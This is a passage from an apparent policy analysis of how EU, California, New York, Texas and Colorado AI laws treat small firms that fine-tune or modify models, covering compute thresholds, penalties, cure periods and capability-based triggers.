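A small firm is more likely to become a provider by building a model into a product and selling it in the EU when the upstream developer has clearly excluded that market. The firm then counts as the provider of the whole model, however little it changed, and has to document a model it did not train. A firm that fine-tunes through the upstream developer's online service is in a safer position because it never controls the weights, and the Commission regards control of the weights as an important sign of who made the modification.

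Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025) point out in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* that a firm that substantially modified an older model after 2 August 2025 may have had duties at once, while the original developer had a grace period until August 2027. They work in compliance and drew on cases from their own practice. In one, a company sold a chatbot platform built on OpenAI's GPT-4. It had changed only the instructions and connected the model to clients' documents, and it concluded that it was not a model provider. It still kept technical records because it needed them to develop the product.

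The threshold for systemic risk may also move. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would soon pass the current threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and that experts and EU governments wanted it updated but the Commission had not committed to doing so. If the Commission raised it to 10²⁶, the fallback threshold for modifiers would also rise tenfold, to 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

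### Lighter paperwork for smaller companies

The AI Act's relief for small and medium-sized enterprises, generally those with fewer than 250 employees, reduces the cost of its duties but does not remove them. The July 2026 amendment extended much of this relief to "small mid-caps", which, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), are larger firms with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. Small mid-caps may use simplified technical documents, which outside certifiers must accept. They also get quality-management requirements scaled to their size, lower caps on fines and priority access to *regulatory sandboxes*, where firms test products under a regulator's supervision.

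For most breaches, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, whichever is lower for a small firm and whichever is higher for a large one. A firm with a turnover of €2 million therefore risks at most €60,000 for failing to label AI-generated content. If it puts its chance of a fine at 5 percent a year, its expected fine is at most €3,000 a year, probably less than proper labelling would cost. In the model of waiting, a low cap reduces *k*, the cost of being caught unprepared.

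The extension to 750 employees is consistent with the American wage data, in which firms with around 500 employees spent the largest share of their wage bill on compliance.

ACT (2026), a trade group for small technology firms, welcomed the changes but noted that the amendment gave no relief on the rules for general-purpose models. It also wanted more templates and practical tools. It cites Commission estimates that compliance costs hundreds of thousands of euros for a single high-risk product, and the delay does not reduce that cost. A cost of €300,000 would be 15 percent of a year's revenue for a firm with a turnover of €2 million.

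### Revenue thresholds in California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, sets two thresholds (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). A "frontier developer" has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including affiliated companies' revenue.

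Only large frontier developers have to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of their models. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Smaller frontier developers must publish a short report with each new model, covering its intended uses and any restrictions. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk.

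A small firm that fine-tunes a frontier model probably does not become a frontier developer, because the definition refers to the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use". The legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It also found that their models "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that California may then need another law.

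The Act requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to update the definitions. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify it. A threshold based on dangerous capabilities would do poorly on both counts, because nobody knows a model's capabilities for certain until it exists.

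New York has copied most of California's approach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Polk (2026). The first version covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the legislature replaced its definition of a large developer with California's revenue test. The legislature also cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one.

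The change matters for well-funded start-ups. A start-up that spends $300 million on training and earns $20 million a year would have had the full duties under the first version. Under the final version it has only the lighter duties, although its model could be as dangerous as any competitor's. Revenue is a reasonable guide to what a company can afford, but an AI company can raise and spend a great deal before it earns much.

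### Rights to cure and federal opposition

Texas and Colorado chose cure periods for their AI laws. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bans a short list of intentional abuses, such as building AI to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. A firm that receives a notice from the attorney general has 60 days to fix the breach. The penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for each breach that the firm could have cured but did not, and $80,000 to $200,000 for each one that cannot be cured. The higher penalty partly answers the objection that cure periods reward waiting, because it removes the reason to wait where the harm would be permanent.

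Colorado's law covers tools that materially influence important decisions about people, such as hiring. From 2027 until 1 January 2030, it gives firms 60 days to fix violations, according to GLACIS (2026), a compliance vendor. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Holland & Knight (2026) adds that the law voids any contract clause that makes one party pay for the other's discriminatory use of such a tool. A large vendor therefore cannot use its standard terms to make a small customer pay for the vendor's discrimination.

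Colorado's 2024 act was originally due to start in February 2026, then on 30 June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler. In May 2026 the state replaced it with the narrower law, which starts in January 2027. The new law focuses on transparency, notice and consumers' rights to challenge a decision (National Law Review, 2026), and drops the requirement for broad risk assessments. Companies that set up a full risk programme under the 2024 act therefore prepared for duties that no longer exist, while those that ignored it lost nothing.

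The federal government opposes laws of this kind. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an executive order of 11 December 2025 that directs agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warns that the Justice Department could challenge the RAISE Act. The order does not cancel any state law; that would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. In Colorado, a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI could delay the new law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). For a small firm, this uncertainty raises *q*, the chance that a deadline will not hold.

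### What a ten-person firm must do

Suppose a ten-person firm in the EU fine-tunes an open-weight model to answer tenants' questions for property managers. The model has 50 billion *active parameters*, those it uses for each token (a word or part of a word). The firm trains it on 100 million tokens of past correspondence. The Commission's guidelines give a standard approximation for training compute, which is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens:

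6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁸ = 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

If the original model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the threshold of one third is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 100,000 times what the firm used. Under the guidelines' assumptions for an Nvidia H100 chip, the firm's run takes about 17 hours on one chip, and a run at the threshold takes about 1.9 million hours. At a rental price of $2 an hour, the firm's run costs $34 and a run at the threshold costs $3.7 million. The firm would have to train on about 11 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

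The firm used 0.0003 percent of the original compute, so a percentage threshold low enough to cover it would also cover almost every hobbyist who has fine-tuned a model.

The firm is nevertheless the provider of an AI system because it sells a chatbot under its own brand. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* treats adapting a model for such a product as the typical case of downstream modification. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) sets out the resulting duties. The chatbot has to tell tenants that they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. If it can also act for the property manager, for example by contacting a plumber, it has to say whom it represents. Since August 2026, new systems have also had to mark the text they generate so that software can detect it. A property manager who uses the system to publish a deepfake must label it.

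Whether the firm faces the heaviest duties depends on its sales material. If the firm presents the chatbot as suitable for any purpose and does not rule out high-risk uses, the Commission's draft guidance treats the system as high-risk. If a client then asked for a version that ranks job applicants, from December 2027 the firm would have to assess that version's risks, document it and provide for human oversight. The simplified forms would be its main relief. The firm could avoid these duties by excluding recruitment in the instructions, provided the exclusion is genuine.

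Some rules apply however small the firm is. The Act's new ban on systems that make non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material also covers any system released without reasonable safeguards against such output. Someone who fine-tunes an image model on a single chip can therefore break this ban. The GDPR applies too, since the tenants' letters contain personal data. The EU's revised product liability rules apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. Hacker and Holweg argue in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that these rules should treat a firm that substantially modifies a model as its manufacturer, so that people harmed by defects could claim compensation from it.

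### Whether size tracks risk

Fine-tuning can weaken an upstream developer's safeguards, sometimes without the downstream developer intending it. It can also make a model better at particular tasks with little compute. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) compare three families of fine-tuned language models with their originals. Fine-tuning each model took less than 10 percent of the compute used to train the original, yet test scores rose noticeably, particularly on narrow tasks such as mathematics. They add that fine-tuning usually does little for a model's general abilities.

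A modified model's danger comes largely from the model it started as. OpenAI tested this in 2025 by fine-tuning gpt-oss, an open-weight model it had not yet released, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that the fine-tuned model still performed worse than o3, one of the company's closed models, and that in biology it added only marginally to what existing open-weight models could do. OpenAI was testing its own product, and the result is reassuring only as long as the available open models are fairly weak.

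The models that small developers can start from are much stronger now. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, still far above its predecessor's 33 percent. Moonshot published the weights in November, so even a firm of ten people can now build on the model.

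Moonshot's decision to filter its data shows the appeal and limits of reducing risk upstream. It affected everyone who downloads the model, without requiring inspections of any of them. But the filtered model still fails only 19 percent of the test, about twice the share it would have failed without the filtering, and remains far more capable than the previous version.

It also matters whether others can put the missing knowledge back. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reported that small models trained without text on biological threats still lacked that knowledge after further training on up to 300 million tokens of such text, three times as much as the ten-person firm used. The models could still use the information when someone supplied it. Nobody has shown that filtering holds up equally well in the largest models.

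Incidents at small firms tend to be different. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the small American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million, partly because it had no system for checking users' ages. Luka reached a very large number of people, including children, without needing many staff. Hacker and Holweg list other ways a modest change can go wrong. A maintenance assistant might rely on outdated manuals and endanger workers, or an insurance chatbot trained on a company's past decisions might repeat the discrimination in them. These cases are hypothetical, but none would require much compute.

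The most serious AI incidents to become public in 2026 happened at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest developers. This supports concentrating catastrophic-risk rules on the largest developers, though the pattern may partly reflect who has to report. California's law does not require a developer that has never trained a model above the compute threshold to report a critical safety incident. Regulators will therefore receive few reports from small firms whether or not those firms are safe, much as the EPA learned little about the factories that stopped testing in 2020.

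Headcount and revenue measure what a firm can afford. Compute is a better measure of danger for firms that train models from scratch, but it is almost useless for judging a firm that downloads one. The EU's list of high-risk uses is more closely tied to harm, since a recruitment tool can treat applicants unfairly whatever the size of the firm behind it.

### Duties upstream first

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) favours starting with the companies that train the original models. It recommends voluntary guidance for everyone, and says that any rules for those companies should require them to reduce the risks from later modifications, for example by restricting what customers can change. Governments would monitor the downstream market and impose targeted duties only on firms that could still raise risks to an unacceptable level. Those duties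 might include testing a modified model for new dangerous capabilities and reporting incidents.

There are practical reasons to regulate upstream developers before downstream ones. Upstream developers are few and generally well resourced, while downstream developers range from individuals to large corporations in many countries. A small firm may also know too little about the underlying model to assess its own changes.

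Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so monitoring may discover a danger after it is too late to remove the model. Williams and colleagues accept that upstream developers cannot predict every modification, and that strict upstream duties may lead them to restrict their models so much that useful products never appear. They can fairly reply that duties on thousands of small firms would not recall the weights either, whereas an upstream developer can filter its data or hold back a model before release. But their plan depends on monitoring that hardly exists, and a government can't know when to introduce targeted duties if the firms below the thresholds report nothing.

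### A lower threshold for fine-tuning

Pistillo and Villalobos proposed a threshold lower than a third, though for a different purpose. They were writing about a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, that required reports from developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The order did not make clear whether fine-tuning counted, so a developer could have trained a model to just below the line and added the rest through fine-tuning. They would count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 percent of the original compute, because at about 14.4 percent it improves performance by a statistically significant amount, roughly 2 percent.

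Under their rule, a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and then fine-tuned with another 1.8 × 10²⁵ would have reached 1.08 × 10²⁶ and required reporting. California's law closes this loophole more simply by counting all fine-tuning a developer applies.

A 2 percent gain in general performance is a poor measure of danger, because a much smaller run can change how a model behaves on one dangerous task. The proposal would not cover the ten-person firm, whose run is 50,000 times smaller than 15 percent of the compute used to train a 10²⁵-operation model. Its defenders can answer that it targets developers who split their training to stay under a threshold, and that companies can check a number in advance. Those are good reasons to count large fine-tuning runs, but they do not change the position of small modifiers.

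The same paper identifies a gap that may matter more for smaller developers. *Distillation* means training a small model to imitate a larger one, and Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing models in such ways can reduce the compute needed by up to a factor of ten. They recommend that regulators account for this reduction. The Commission's guidelines instead let a developer exclude the compute used to train the larger model, so a distilled model can be considerably more capable than one would expect from its counted compute.

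### Triggers based on capability

Others would look at what the modification does. Hacker and Holweg propose combining a compute threshold with a structured check of whether a change introduces or amplifies risk. A firm would list the ways its modified model could fail and rate each by severity, likelihood and how hard it would be to detect. Duties would grow with the extent of the modification and the harm it could do. Endal and colleagues agree that a compute threshold alone may miss changes that use little compute but alter a model's risks, and that downstream firms may struggle to estimate compute.

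The EU already has a capability test in principle, since the Commission's one-third threshold only indicates whether a model has changed significantly. But a small firm will rely on the threshold because it is quick to calculate. Checking a model's consequences takes judgement, so two firms with the same model could reach different answers. A careless firm would probably find fewer risks than a careful one, and so give itself fewer duties.

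Hacker and Holweg propose dividing the testing between the upstream developer and the firm that modifies the model. The developer would test the original model against standard benchmarks and publish the results, and the modifier would test only its own version in the setting where people will use it. If the original remains available, anyone can run both versions and see which one caused a problem. Hacker and Holweg would also simplify compliance for small firms but keep those firms fully liable for harm. This is sensible because a small firm would have less to prepare in advance, while injured customers could still claim compensation. It works less well if a firm has no insurance and can't afford to pay damages.

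### The case for sparing small firms

Williams and colleagues note that upstream developers generally lack the capacity or specialist knowledge to adapt their models for every hospital, school or factory, so much of the models' benefit depends on downstream firms. This gives small firms a stronger case for leniency than their own costs do. If each of them had to run its own safety evaluations, many would leave the market, and customers would buy finished products from the largest developers instead.

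The GDPR's effects give some support to exempting small firms, since websites tended to drop smaller vendors and keep Google and Facebook after it began to apply. But if AI customers also choose large suppliers because they worry about their own liability, an exemption will not change that choice.

A hiring tool that wrongly rejects someone does the same harm whether its maker is large or small, and a small firm may be the least able to notice the mistake. ACT's requests partly address this problem. It asked for templates and practical guidance, which would lower the cost of complying without removing the duty. It also warned that there may not be enough approved certifiers by December 2027. A shortage would hurt small firms most because large companies can book certifiers early, and exempting small firms from paperwork would not create more certifiers.
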